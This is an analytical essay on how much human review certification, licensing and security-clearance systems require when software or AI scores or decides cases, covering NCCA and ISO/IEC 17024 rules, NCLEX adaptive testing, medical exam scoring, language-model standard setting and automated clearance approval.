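NCCA's definition of an AI system includes "rules-based expert systems", which also follow rules that people wrote. Read literally, a person would have to review each refusal by a small expert system that turns down applicants with too few hours of supervised work, but not the results of an adaptive exam that fails a thousand people in a month. Psychometricians have studied adaptive tests for decades, and that track record may be a good practical reason to exempt them, but "predefined rules" doesn't describe it very well.

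### Approving every decision or checking a sample

The draft NCCA released for public comment in December 2024 was simpler and stricter. Qualified human experts had to approve *all* AI-assisted certification decisions, favourable or not. The draft lacked the exemption for adaptive testing. It defined AI broadly, as data processing that performs tasks associated with human intelligence, and called for research to validate any real-time AI decisions in running or scoring a test. That provision might well have covered adaptive exams.

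By April, NCCA had added the passage on sampling. The programme must check a random or targeted sample of the AI's decisions at suitable intervals for accuracy, fairness and consistency. It no longer has to audit every decision as it happens.

NCCA also changed a phrase in the rule on adverse decisions. In the draft, AI outputs couldn't be the "final determinant" of such a decision. In the final version, AI must not "make final determinations". In the case of the forty unread refusals, a person made every final determination, but the software's labels determined all forty results. The draft wording would have ruled that out, and the final wording, taken alone, probably doesn't. NCCA may not have intended any difference.

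Standard 8 poses the bigger difficulty, because NCCA kept a rule much like the draft's approval rule and moved it there. Before the final determination, people must review, audit and approve "any" AI output that contributes to a certification decision. It's hard to see how a programme can do this while checking only a sample under Standard 5.

On a strict reading, Standard 8 takes precedence, and a person must approve each candidate's result. The general part of the guidance supports this reading, because it tells programmes to have qualified people validate all AI-assisted decisions. But under this reading, the permission to sample would almost never apply to the decisions that matter most. The reading also conflicts with Standard 19, where NCCA says that programmes don't need to have a person review every score.

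The alternative reading of Standard 8 allows approval in batches. A qualified person checks a sample of the results, looks into anything odd, and then approves the whole group before the programme releases it. This reading requires interpreting "any" loosely, but it fits Standard 19 and is probably what NCCA meant, since NCCA added the language on sampling after a public consultation.

Whether people review every result or only a sample of the passes has a large effect on reviewers' time. Suppose a model marks 10,000 recorded interviews and recommends 8,000 passes and 2,000 fails, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every interview takes 2,500 hours. Reviewing every fail and one pass in twenty takes 600 hours, but if 80 of the recommended passes are mistakes, the sample will catch only about four.

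Even the 600-hour version assumes that failing an exam counts as an adverse decision. NCCA refers programmes to its commentary on Standard 6 for the meaning of that term. If an ordinary failing score counts, a person must lead a review for each of the 2,000 people who fail, and the relief in Standard 19 helps only with passes. If it doesn't count, a programme could fail all 2,000 on a model's marks after a person has looked at a few dozen recordings and approved the batch.

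Giving refusals more attention than approvals makes sense as a way to be fair to candidates, but less so as a way to protect the public, because reviewing refusals alone can only increase the number of people certified. NCCA's requirement to audit favourable decisions too partly addresses this problem, because an audit can show that a model is too lenient.

### Whether ISO/IEC 17024 requires a person to decide

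In both the final draft and the 2026 edition of the international standard, clause 4.2 makes the certification body responsible for its certification decisions, which it "shall not delegate". This looks at first like a rule that a person must decide. The clause covers granting, suspending and withdrawing certificates, so it doesn't single out adverse decisions as NCCA does.

But the clause keeps the decision with an *organisation*. Its most obvious use is to stop a certification body from letting a training school or testing company decide who gets a certificate. It is much less clear whether a body delegates a decision when it runs a model on its own computers. Using a calculator to add up marks is clearly not delegation. A body that lets a vendor's model issue certificates overnight, with no staff involved, seems to have delegated at least part of the decision, though it could reply that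 it chose the model, tested it and remains liable for every result.

Clause 6.5 deals with AI directly. In the final draft, ISO/IEC requires a certification body that uses AI to do the following:

- verify, manage and monitor it on an ongoing basis
- validate its outcomes with subject matter experts
- make sure that staff are competent to use and oversee it
- provide human oversight
- show that its use is valid, reliable and fair
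- disclose the AI to anyone who communicates or interacts with it, and get that person's acknowledgement.

Human oversight doesn't require anyone to see each case. "Validate" probably means studying a large set of results, since that is how testing specialists usually validate a scoring method, though it could mean that an expert checks every outcome.

Clause 6.5 applies when AI performs "any part of the certification process", and ISO's definition of that process includes the decision on certification. This wording suggests that AI could make the decision too, provided the body meets the six conditions. The clause was also the natural place to prohibit this if the drafters thought that AI must never decide, and it contains no such prohibition.

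In an earlier draft of the revision, by contrast, clause 9.4 required the "personnel" who make certification decisions to be competent to judge whether a candidate has met the requirements, and not to have taken part in examining or training that candidate. ISO defines personnel as individuals, such as committee members, volunteers and contractors, so the term doesn't cover an AI model. The drafters therefore assumed that people would make the decisions, although they didn't write that only personnel may do so.

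The drafters were more explicit about appeals. Clause 9.8.6 of the same draft requires "persons" who weren't involved in the original decision either to decide the appeal or to review and approve the result. This at least shows that the drafters could explicitly require a person's approval when they wanted to.

ISO seems to require that people oversee the AI, and to assume, but not require, that a person makes the certification decision. The 2026 edition keeps clause 9.4, titled "Decision on certification", and still defines personnel as individuals. The details of 9.4 could have changed between the earlier draft and publication, since ISO revised other provisions on AI. For example, the earlier draft required bodies to publish the context and extent of their AI use. The ISO/IEC final draft dropped that rule and kept only the duty to tell people who interact with the AI.

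### Accreditors read the standard more strictly

A certification body's accreditation depends on how its accreditor reads the standard, and two American accreditors have read it more strictly than it is worded. *Implementing a Locked-Down Generative AI Model to Establish Validity, Reliability, and Fairness*, an article from ANSI, the organisation that ANAB belongs to, states that "certification decisions cannot be made by AI." ANSI cites no clause and gives no argument for this. The article lists human oversight as a separate requirement, which suggests that ANSI doesn't think requiring oversight would by itself rule out a decision by AI.

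ANSI is less strict about earlier stages. For instance, it suggests that a body could validate a model by having it carry out a cut score study and comparing the result with a study by experts. NCCA wants experts to assess any cut score a model suggests critically before it affects the passing standard. A body that adopted the model's cut score without this review would give AI far more influence than if it let AI sign certificates. If the cut score on an exam rises from 130 to 133, everyone who scores 130, 131 or 132 fails, however carefully a person approves the results.

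The "locking" in ANSI's title means freezing a model between validation studies, so that people who take the exam in September face the same standard as people who took it in March. The body then unlocks the model at planned intervals, updates it with new data and validates it again. Locking is a useful safeguard, but it has little to do with who signs the decision. A human examiner who grows stricter over the year creates the same unfairness, and her standard can't be locked as a model can.

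The accreditor PJLA takes a similar position on decisions. *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026), a presentation on the final draft, lists "No AI-only decisions" among the key expectations of clause 9. This is weaker than ANSI's statement because it forbids only decisions made without a person, so a hurried signature would satisfy it. In an article from the same month, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (2026), Anastasopoulos interprets the human oversight in clause 6.5 as meaning that human authority must remain "decisive", which would require much more of the person signing.

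His article also contains some evidence against these readings. He describes a draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, a related standard on certification schemes, which covers assessment work that automated tools do entirely on their own. The draft treats the people who design, deploy or operate the tools as indirectly performing the assessment, and so as responsible for it, rather than forbidding such work. The argument from accountability seemed to leave open this approach, in which someone answers for the system without deciding each case.

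A body that wants accreditation will probably follow its accreditor and have a person make the decision. It is less clear what will count as evidence of that person's work. At ANAB's webinar on the revision, *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, attendees asked how to document human oversight. One asked whether experts who review exam questions must leave a marked-up copy of each question, or whether a general note in the minutes would be enough. A marked-up copy is stronger evidence, because a note records only that someone reported reading the question.

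### A certification body's own policy

BCRSP shows how a certification body might write its own rules alongside these standards. Its board approved ten principles in June 2024 and plans to review them every six months. BCRSP's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) commits it to weighing the risks before it uses AI in any process connected to certification, and to telling candidates when, where and how it does so. This commitment to tell candidates is broader than the disclosure duty in ISO's final draft because it applies whether or not a candidate interacts with the AI.

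None of the principles reserves the certification decision for a person. On accountability, BCRSP says that it will track and report "decisions made by AI systems" and keep a clear chain of responsibility for them, which implies that AI systems will make some decisions. These could be minor, such as flagging an incomplete form, and the principles include no statement that BCRSP lets AI decide who gets a certificate. As an accredited body, BCRSP must also follow ISO/IEC 17024, even on points that its own policy omits.

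In the full text of its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* principles, BCRSP promises that subject matter experts will review any content, such as exam questions, that it uses to make decisions about someone's skills. The public summary says that experts verify "content and decisions". A candidate who read only the summary could reasonably expect an expert to check an AI decision about her, which the full text does not clearly promise.

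BCRSP also promises to explain how its AI systems reach their conclusions, including some insight into the algorithms. This is easy for a program that follows written rules, but perhaps not for a large learned model. A body that took this promise seriously might have to avoid using such models for scoring, which would restrict AI more than many rules about who signs the final decision.

### A failed crane test under both sets of rules

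Owen Pratt, another invented candidate, wants a certificate to operate cranes. In the practical test, he lifts a load, steers it between poles and sets it down inside a painted circle. A model scores a video of the test by deducting points for mistakes, and he needs 75 out of 100 to pass. The model gives him 71 and recommends a fail. It wrongly deducted 8 points for the load hitting a pole, when only the load's shadow had crossed it, so his score should have been 79.

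The table shows how each set of rules would apply to his case. The ISO clauses on AI, decisions and appeals are from the 2025 drafts. The NCCA entries are based on the assumption that a failed test counts as an adverse decision.

| Situation | NCCA guidance | ISO/IEC 17024 |
|---|---|---|
| The model recommends a fail | A person leads a review and makes the final determination | Competent staff who didn't examine Owen are expected to decide, with human oversight of the model |
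| The model recommends a pass | People audit a sample, and approve results singly or in batches depending on how one reads Standard 8 | The same as for a fail |
| A vendor supplied the model | The programme remains accountable for it | The body remains responsible and can't delegate the decision |
| Owen wants to know about the model | The programme must tell the public about AI's role in scoring | The body must tell him if he communicates or interacts with the AI |
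| Owen appeals and loses | AI still can't make the final adverse determination | People who weren't involved in the first decision must decide the appeal or approve the result |

Under NCCA's guidance, Owen's chances depend on whether his reviewer watches the recording. If she does, she will probably notice the shadow and override the model. If she reads only a score sheet with the entry "struck pole 4, minus 8", she will see no reason to disagree. NCCA requires her to be qualified and to lead the review, but doesn't tell her to watch the recording.

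The ISO clauses create a different problem. If an experienced crane operator re-marks the recording to check the model, she has arguably taken part in the examination, so under clause 9.4 somebody else has to make the certification decision. That second person has a score and a list of requirements but may never see the recording. The same clause forbids him to grant a certificate until Owen has met every requirement, so if the score is 71, he can't certify Owen on the basis of a good feeling.

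This separation is useful because it stops an examiner from certifying a friend or a former student. But it means that the score has usually settled the outcome before anyone makes the formal decision. A body could satisfy ANSI's rule that AI can't make certification decisions by having a clerk compare 71 with 75. Owen mainly needs a human examiner who watches him handle the load. ISO defines an examiner as a *person* who conducts and scores an exam that requires judgement, which suggests that a person should mark a test like his. But clause 6.5 allows AI to perform any part of the process, and a vendor could say that its model exercises no judgement because it only measures distances and swings.

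Owen may also never learn that a model marked him. He drove a crane in front of some cameras, which probably doesn't count as interacting with AI. ISO's final draft might therefore not require the body to tell him about the model, although the body must still describe its assessments publicly. If he thinks a human examiner watched the whole test and saw a collision, he may assume he was mistaken about the pole and not appeal. An appeal is the only stage at which the draft explicitly requires a person to make or approve the decision.

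Suppose the model makes the opposite mistake and classifies a real collision as a shadow. Another candidate gets 79 when she should have had 71, and she won't appeal. Under NCCA's guidance, someone would watch her recording if it landed in the audit sample, or if NCCA does mean that people must review every result. Under ISO's rules, the person making the decision would see a score above 75 and a complete file, and would have no particular reason to open the video.

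## Nursing and medical licensing exams, where a fixed rule decides who passes

Once a candidate starts the NCLEX, the licensing exam for American nurses, no person decides whether she passes. The exam belongs to the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), the association of the boards that license nurses. It has one version for registered nurses and another for practical nurses, who are licensed to do less. NCSBN's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, a page for candidates, introduces the scoring rules with the words "The computer decides whether you passed or failed".

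NCSBN moved the nursing licensing exam from paper to computers in April 1994. Its use of a fixed rule to decide who passes is probably the strongest counterexample to the idea that a person should decide every case. If that idea is right, the nursing boards have been doing something wrong for three decades, unless people can decide a case without looking at it.

### How the computer picks the questions

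On a paper exam everyone answers the same questions, so strong candidates spend much of their time on easy ones that reveal little about their ability. In computerised adaptive testing, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability after every answer and uses that estimate to choose the next question. According to NCSBN's *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), it looks for a question that the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. It also keeps to a required mix of topics and skips questions she saw on an earlier attempt.

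To do this, the computer needs people and questions on the same scale. NCSBN uses the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. If θ is a candidate's ability and b is a question's difficulty, the probability that she answers correctly is

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Only the gap between θ and b matters. When they are equal, P is 50%. When she is one unit above the question, P is about 73%, and when she is one unit below, it is about 27%. Psychometricians call the unit a logit. (Some NCLEX questions have several right answers and give partial credit, which needs an extended version of the formula.)

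Each exam contains 15 unscored questions, according to ATI (2026), a company that sells exam preparation. NCSBN uses real candidates' answers to work out how hard those questions are before counting them towards anyone's result.

The computer then estimates the ability that best fits a candidate's answers. Two candidates can each get about half their questions right, but one can pass while the other fails because the first had much harder questions.

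### When the exam stops

Since 1 April 2026, the cut score has been 0.0 logits for registered nurses and −0.18 for practical nurses (NCSBN, 2026). The two exams use separate scales, so these numbers don't show that one standard is lower than the other. A score of 0.0 is a point on the scale and doesn't mean no ability.

Both exams have between 85 and 150 questions and a five-hour limit. NCSBN ends them in one of three ways:

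- From the 85th question on, the computer stops as soon as it is 95% certain that the candidate is above or below the cut score. This is the most common ending.
- If it is still uncertain after 150 questions, it ignores the 95% requirement. She passes if her final estimate is at or above the cut score, and otherwise fails.
- If time runs out first, she fails if she has answered fewer than 85 questions. If she has answered at least 85, her final estimate settles it.

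The certainty depends on the standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from her real ability. Each answer contributes information equal to P(1 − P). This is largest, at 0.25, when P is 50%, which is why the computer aims for questions she has an even chance of getting right. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so if every scored question contributes the full 0.25, it is 2/√n after n scored questions.

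According to Gorham and Bontempo's *Repeater Patterns on NCLEX using CAT versus NCLEX using Paper-and-Pencil Testing* (1996), the computer multiplied the standard error by 1.65 (more exactly 1.645) to get a one-sided 95% margin. It kept giving the candidate questions until the candidate's distance from the cut score exceeded that margin.

Suppose that rule still applies, and that Tess Moreno, an invented candidate, has an estimated ability 0.30 logits above the cut score after 85 scored questions. Her standard error is about 0.22, so she needs a lead of about 0.36 to pass at that point, and the exam continues. If her estimate stays at 0.30, the required lead shrinks as she answers more questions, and she passes at the 121st scored question, which is the 136th overall when the 15 unscored questions are included.

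| Questions seen | Questions that count | Standard error | Lead needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 70 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 85 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 136 | 121 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 150 | 135 | 0.17 | 0.28 (no longer required) |

A real exam would take a little longer to reach the same certainty, because few questions match a candidate's ability exactly.

Tess's lead of 0.30 is small. She has a 57% chance of correctly answering a question exactly as hard as the cut score, compared with 50% for someone who barely meets the standard. Candidates even closer to the cut score go to question 150, where the 95% requirement no longer applies. Someone who finishes 0.01 above the cut score passes, although the chance that her true ability is above it is only about 52%.

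Changes to these rules have affected who passes. In the 1990s, as Gorham and Bontempo describe, a candidate who ran out of time passed only if all of her last 60 ability estimates were above the cut score. Today only the final estimate counts. A slow candidate whose estimate dipped below the cut score once, forty questions from the end, would have failed under the old rule but could pass under the new one. NCSBN's rule change could therefore alter her result without anyone reviewing her file.

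### How often a second exam would give a different result

An older note, NCSBN's *Reliability of the NCLEX examinations*, explains how NCSBN estimates the exam's consistency. If p is the probability that a candidate's real ability is above the cut score, the chance that two exams would give that candidate the same result is p² + (1 − p)². For Tess, at the moment she passes, p is about 0.95 and the chance is about 90%. For someone exactly at the cut score, it is 50%. The average over all candidates was usually between 87% and 92%, so roughly one candidate in ten would have got a different result on another day with the same ability.

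That is a lot of people, but a human reviewer could do very little for them. The record contains their answers and no other evidence about their nursing, so a reviewer who overruled the computer would be relying on a hunch.

Retaking the exam does more good. NCSBN allows up to eight attempts a year, at least 45 days apart, though some boards allow fewer. Gorham and Bontempo studied 19,119 people who failed and retook the exam in the first two years of computer testing. On the second attempt, 52.8% passed, almost the same as the 52.9% they found for the old paper exam. Of those who took it a third time, 39.3% passed. Some of the people who passed on a retake had surely studied in between, and others were probably fit to practise all along.

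The 95% rule requires the same confidence to pass a candidate as to fail one, even though a candidate who wrongly fails can retake the exam in seven weeks and nobody retests a nurse who wrongly passed.

### Simulated patients in the medical licensing exam

Counting right answers takes little judgement, but the US medical licensing exam also uses a computer to score work that doctors would otherwise have to assess. Step 3, the last part of the exam, includes simulated patients. For example, a candidate reads that a man has arrived with chest pain, types in orders for tests and treatments, and moves a simulated clock forward. The man gets better or worse depending on what she does, and the computer records each order and its time.

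Researchers at NBME, the organisation that develops the exam, worked out how to score these lists in the 1990s. They asked physicians to read a sample of them and rate how well each candidate had managed the patient. They then used regression to find the weights that best predicted those ratings from things a computer can count, such as helpful orders, risky orders and delays. The computer could apply the same weights to later candidates, so each candidate's score roughly predicted the rating the physicians would have given her.

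With invented numbers, the formula might start at 2 points, add 0.8 for each essential order, and subtract 1.1 for each dangerous order and 0.05 for each minute of delay. A candidate who places five essential orders after ten minutes gets 5.5. Another who places the same orders after thirty minutes and also orders one dangerous drug gets 3.4.

The 0.8 and the 1.1 come from a regression that fits the ratings as closely as possible, not from any physician's choice. This can produce weights that nobody intended. If the more careful candidates also happened to order more blood tests, the formula might reward blood tests, including useless ones. But the formula is short enough that a physician can read it, notice the strange weight and ask for its removal.

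If a candidate has a good reason for an unusual treatment, a physician reading her list might see what she was trying to do, while the formula has no entry for it. The argument from individual justice applies here too, but it is weaker than in a disciplinary case, because every candidate with that simulated patient faces the same facts and the exam's developers can study the sensible approaches in advance.

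### Where the cut score comes from

The nursing exam's rule is only as good as the passing standard it uses. The Angoff method sets a standard by adding up panellists' estimates to get a number of correct answers. That doesn't work directly on an adaptive exam, because everyone gets different questions.

Psychometricians can avoid this problem by solving the Rasch formula for ability. If the panel thinks a barely qualified nurse has a 60% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −0.40, her ability must be −0.40 + ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.0. They average these estimates across all the questions to get a recommended cut score in logits.

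The panel advises NCSBN's Board of Directors, which sets the standard and reconsiders it every three years. In December 2022, the Board voted to keep the existing standards for a redesigned exam that put more emphasis on clinical judgement (NCSBN, 2022).

Besides the panel's recommendation, the Board receives the panellists' qualifications, a survey of educators and employers, a record of past standards and candidates' results under them, and information on how well prepared school leavers interested in nursing are. NCSBN describes the passing standard as the minimum ability required for safe and effective entry-level practice. The school leavers' preparation seems to have little to do with that ability, but it helps predict how many future candidates will fail, which matters to anyone worried about a shortage of nurses.

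Whatever the Board makes of this information, no later step in the process affects as many people as its choice of standard.

### Language models on an Angoff panel

A panel is expensive, and its members disagree. Kassab (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, tested whether language models could do the panel's job on a final exam in basic medical science at a university in Dubai. The exam had 120 four-option questions and was taken by 73 second-year students.

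Ten faculty members had two hours of training and then estimated, for each question, how many barely competent students would get it right. Five language models (versions of GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, MedGemma and Claude) made the same estimates. Each model received the training slides, the questions with their answers, and the students' past grades, which the faculty had also seen. No model received the faculty's estimates or those of the other models.

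| | Ten faculty members | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut score | 69.13% | 68.94% |
| Lowest and highest individual cut scores | 59.23% and 81.21% | 66.18% and 72.15% |
| Share of variation due to differences between raters | 16.4% | 2.6% |
| Correlation of estimates with how students actually did on each question | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| Students passing, after an adjustment | 52 of 73 | 52 of 73 |

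The averages are very close, but the most lenient and the strictest faculty members differed by 22 percentage points, or about 26 questions, compared with only 6 points for the models. Whether a student passed could therefore depend heavily on which faculty members agreed to serve on a small panel.

Kassab reports that the two methods agreed perfectly on which students passed, but this adds no evidence beyond the averages. The adjusted cut scores were 64.67% and 64.48%, and both require 78 correct answers on a 120-question exam, so the two methods had to pass the same students.

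A cut score can be right even when the difficulty estimates for individual questions are wrong, because it depends only on their average and the errors can cancel out. The result therefore need not conflict with the earlier finding that language models judge difficulty poorly. The models' estimates, with a correlation of 0.552, accounted for about 30% of the variation in difficulty between questions. The faculty's accounted for about 19%, though Kassab didn't test whether the gap between the two correlations could be due to chance.

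The consistency of the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they probably learned from much of the same text. Agreement among five of them is therefore worth less than agreement among five independent judges, as Kassab also notes. Each model ran only once, so nobody knows how much its answers would change on a second run. The past grades may also have pulled both groups towards the same number. The result comes from one exam at one university. It is promising for using models as an inexpensive second opinion, but Kassab doesn't recommend letting them set cut scores alone.

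Two human choices in the study mattered more than the choice between faculty and models, and more accurate probability estimates wouldn't settle either one. Kassab lowered both Angoff cut scores by one standard error of measurement to allow for the exam's imprecision, which took the pass mark from 83 correct answers to 78. That gives borderline students the benefit of the doubt, but a licensing board worried about patients could just as reasonably raise the pass mark by the same amount. Kassab also tried a different method, which bases the cut score on how the best students did, and it failed 26 students compared with 21 under the Angoff method.

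### What people still decide

People write and review the questions on the nursing exam. In the year to March 2026, 58 writers produced 2,022 new questions for the registered nurses' version, and reviewers checked 5,396, according to NCSBN. State boards can inspect questions twice a year and object to those that don't match entry-level practice or their own state's law. If a candidate challenges a question at the test centre, staff investigate and a committee decides whether to keep it.

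The state boards also decide who may sit the exam and who gets extra time or other adjustments for a disability. Only they can release official results. Passing is only one requirement, so a board can use its discretion to refuse a licence to someone who passed, perhaps because of a criminal record, but it can't ordinarily license someone who failed.

The same is true of suspected cheating. NCSBN may cancel a result if it judges that there is reason to doubt it, even with no evidence that the candidate did anything wrong. Its examples are unusual answer patterns and unusual jumps in score between attempts. The candidate may get a free retest, but her only means of redress is an appeal.

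Suppose a candidate fails, gives up her night job, studies for three months and comes back with a far higher score. Statistically, she could look exactly like someone who had bought the questions. A person who can hear her explanation and check it is much more useful here than one who signs off the computer's arithmetic. In this case human attention falls on a suspicious pass, whereas NCCA's guidance, which exempts adaptive testing, puts more emphasis on refusals.

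An ordinary fail leaves almost nothing to review. NCSBN has every exam scored twice, once at the test centre and again after the record reaches Pearson, the company that runs the testing. A computer applies the same rule both times, so the second scoring can detect a corrupted file but not a flaw in the rule itself.

### Whether a rule written in advance is a human decision

A defender of human decisions could say that people decided Tess's case in advance. Before she registered, NCSBN's Board had settled what would happen to anyone who was 0.30 above the cut score after 121 scored questions.

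A fixed rule has several advantages. The Board chose the standard without knowing whose career depended on it, so it couldn't favour a friend or punish a rival. Its members can defend their choice in public and change it if they were wrong. Anybody with Tess's answers and the difficulty of each question can recompute her result. Tess can't do this herself because the questions are secret, so she has to trust that someone else has checked.

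But this reply can apply too broadly. Huq points out that people are also involved in designing every machine-learning system. If involvement in the design were enough, a board could hand all its decisions to a language model and still say that people made them.

A more careful version requires that the people who adopted the rule could know in advance what result it would give for a given set of answers, and that someone else can check afterwards that it gave that result. By this standard, a pass or fail on the nursing exam is a human decision, even though the software determines the result.

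The question difficulties in the nursing exam come from data, so it isn't quite enough to ask whether people wrote the rule or a computer learned it from data. But each difficulty has a single meaning that people chose. A difficulty of −0.40 means that candidates with an ability of −0.40 get the question right half the time, and NCSBN can test that on the next few thousand candidates.

The Step 3 formula is a borderline case. Physicians didn't choose its weights, but if they read, understand and approve them, they come close to having written them. If nobody reads the weights, the formula is only a machine imitation of doctors' judgment.

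This reasoning doesn't apply to large learned models. Suppose a medical board replaces the formula with a language model that marks the list of orders. The board freezes the model, so the same list always gets the same mark, and finds that it agrees with physicians on 95% of a trial set. Rerunning the model on a candidate's list would reproduce her mark, but it wouldn't show whether the mark follows from anything the board decided, because the board never considered the billions of numbers inside the model and couldn't have understood them if it had.

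Nobody can fully state the rule that a human examiner follows either, but when an examiner marks the list, a person has at least looked at this candidate's work and can be asked about it. The board may be sensible to trust a frozen model that is usually right, and it can answer for that choice. But for a candidate among the 5% the model gets wrong, no person made the decision, either in advance or at marking. Much the same applies when AI marks essays.

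A board that wants to use such a model could have it only fill in a checklist that physicians wrote, with items such as whether the candidate ordered a heart tracing in the first ten minutes. A published formula could then convert the checklist into a mark. The model would still make mistakes, but a candidate who disputed her result could point to the line where she ordered the tracing, and anyone at the board could check it.

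## US security clearances, where software may approve but only people may refuse

The US government lets software use a fixed rule to make someone eligible for Secret information without any official reading the file. Unlike the computer that scores the nursing exam, which can fail candidates as well as pass them, this software can't refuse anyone. If it finds an answer that isn't on its list of acceptable ones, an adjudicator has to decide.

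The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, is responsible for 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

### What an adjudicator weighs

An applicant fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, drug use, debts and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with records from the FBI, credit bureaus, local police, employers and schools. A Tier 3 investigation supports a Secret clearance, and a deeper Tier 5 investigation supports a Top Secret clearance. A Tier 1 investigation is for low-risk government jobs and the cards that let staff into federal buildings, and doesn't lead to a clearance.

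The investigators don't decide who gets a clearance. Their agency gives the finished file a code for how serious its problems are, and an adjudicator then reviews it using what DCSA describes as a standard set of guidelines.

Those guidelines are in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4, which the Director of National Intelligence put into effect in 2017. It has thirteen headings, including foreign influence, money, drugs, criminal conduct and honesty, and under each it lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For example, large unpaid debts raise a concern because someone who needs money may be tempted to sell secrets. The concern is smaller if the debts came from a medical emergency and the applicant has been paying them off.

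The adjudicator then has to consider the "whole person". SEAD 4 names nine factors, including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, whether they have changed, and whether somebody could use it to blackmail them. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

This is about as close as a government manual gets to the individual justice that Binns defends. But an adjudicator has little use for it when the file shows no debts, arrests, foreign contacts or other concerns, because there is no conduct to judge by how serious or recent it was.

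### How eAdjudication approves a file

The Pentagon began approving such files automatically in 2010, a process called electronic adjudication, or eAdjudication. Its legal basis is a 1995 executive order on access to classified information, which President Bush amended in 2008 to allow automated procedures. *Tier 1 and Tier 3 eAdjudication Business Rule Validation* (Youpa, Baweja and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that the first version saved nearly $3.2 million, the pay of more than 28 full-time staff. In 2016 several agencies met to write government-wide rules, according to DCSA's *e-Adjudication*.

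For a Secret-level case, the software worked through five steps:

1. It checks that it can read the file, that the file includes a full name and Social Security number, and that the investigating agency labelled it "no issues".
2. It compares each answer on the questionnaire with the expected one. For example, the expected answer to whether the applicant has used illegal drugs is "no".
3. It compares the result of each record check with a list of permissible results. A missing check or an unexpected extra one counts as an exception.
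4. It searches internal security files for any incident since the investigation began.
5. If it has found no exceptions, it grants eligibility. A single exception sends the file to an adjudicator.

The software doesn't calculate an overall score, so a good record in one area can't make up for an exception in another. Suppose Lena Ortiz, an invented applicant, has a job offer from a company that repairs military radios. Investigators label her file "no issues". But she wrote that she finished college in June instead of May, and her father is a Mexican citizen. The software flags both facts, and her file goes into a queue. Once an adjudicator opens it, he will probably approve her in a few minutes.

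Baweja, Morse and colleagues (2020) write in *eAdjudication* that the software performs no adjudication, because it only recognises clean cases and leaves anything that needs weighing to people. That description is slightly odd for a program that makes people eligible for access to classified information, but it fits the design. In the terms used for licensing boards, the software's use is determinative when it approves a case and assistive when it refers one to a person.

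The software also relies on an earlier judgement, the "no issues" label. If the investigating agency overlooks a problem and labels the file clean, the software may miss it too, because most of the later checks compare codes that the same investigation produced.

### The 2020 test

Baweja and colleagues worked with PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre for personnel security. They ran the rules on finished cases and compared the results with the adjudicators' decisions. Then they loosened the rules in stages to see how many more files would pass. The counts for the strictest and loosest versions follow.

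| | Secret level (Tier 3) | Low-risk jobs and access cards (Tier 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Files tested | 6,331 | 2,694 |
| Files with an outcome counted as unfavourable | 1 | 12 |
| Approved under the existing rules | 224 | 428 |
| Approved under the loosest rules | 787 | 945 |
| Unfavourable cases that the software approved | 0 | 0 |

At the Secret level, the existing rules approved 3.5% of the files and would have sent 6,107 to a person. All but one of those ended favourably. The loosest rules approved 12.4%.

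Many of the flags look trivial. The software flagged 17-year-old boys for not having registered for the draft, although the law doesn't require registration until 18. Correcting this added only five approvals. The software also flagged 1,114 files because of a relative's citizenship, most often Mexican, and 1,390 because of the credit check. Another 468 applicants had admitted using illegal drugs.

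Some of the loosening was equally minor, such as accepting a file when the letter to a former employer had come back as undeliverable. The last change was more significant because it let the software approve files with the seriousness code E, which the researchers define as "other disqualifying issues". They had noticed that these files drew much the same flags as the "no issues" ones. Accepting them added 196 approvals, all for people whom adjudicators had also approved, so the change may well be safe.

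### What the test cannot show

Baweja and colleagues acknowledge that with one unfavourable case they can't guarantee that a rule would never approve someone it shouldn't. The arithmetic shows how little the test can say. Suppose the software wrongly approves a share *m* of the people whom adjudicators would refuse. The chance that it stops *n* such people in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ

By the usual 95% standard, a miss rate *m* is compatible with a perfect record if it gives at least a 5% chance of one. *m* could therefore be as high as about 22% given the twelve unfavourable Tier 1 cases, and as high as 95% given the single Secret-level case.

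Even these figures overstate how many people were refused. The person in the one Secret-level case had received only a statement of reasons, the letter that warns of a possible refusal, and hadn't yet replied. Of the twelve Tier 1 cases, seven were approvals with a warning or similar condition, four were approvals after a second office had looked at them, and one was a denial.

The sample also left out some of the most informative files. The central adjudication office could approve Tier 1 applicants, but it sent doubtful cases back to the hiring organisation. Baweja and colleagues excluded 246 such transfers because they couldn't tell whether the adjudicator had found something bad or merely lacked information. This was reasonable, but it probably removed many of the people it was most important for the software not to approve.

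Agreement with adjudicators is a poor measure here too, because a program that approved everyone would have agreed with them on 6,330 of the 6,331 Secret-level files.

The software's results look much better in the tests that Youpa and colleagues reported two years earlier, but those tests couldn't reveal a wrongful approval at the Secret level. Every file tested had the "no issues" label, and none of the Secret-level files had ended in refusal. The software approved 55% of Secret-level files, 69% of reinvestigations of people who already had a clearance, and 47% of Tier 1 files.

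The label doesn't explain the whole difference. In the 2020 sample, 2,084 Secret-level files had the label, and the existing rules approved only about 11% of them. Baweja and colleagues attribute many of the failures to checks that had been added to investigations without matching rules in the software, such as immigration checks on an applicant's family.

Youpa and colleagues also found that adjudicators were not always a reliable standard of correctness. Adjudicators had sent back a number of Tier 1 files that the software approved. On review, staff found that the adjudicators should have approved all of them but had mistaken them for childcare cases, which follow a different procedure.

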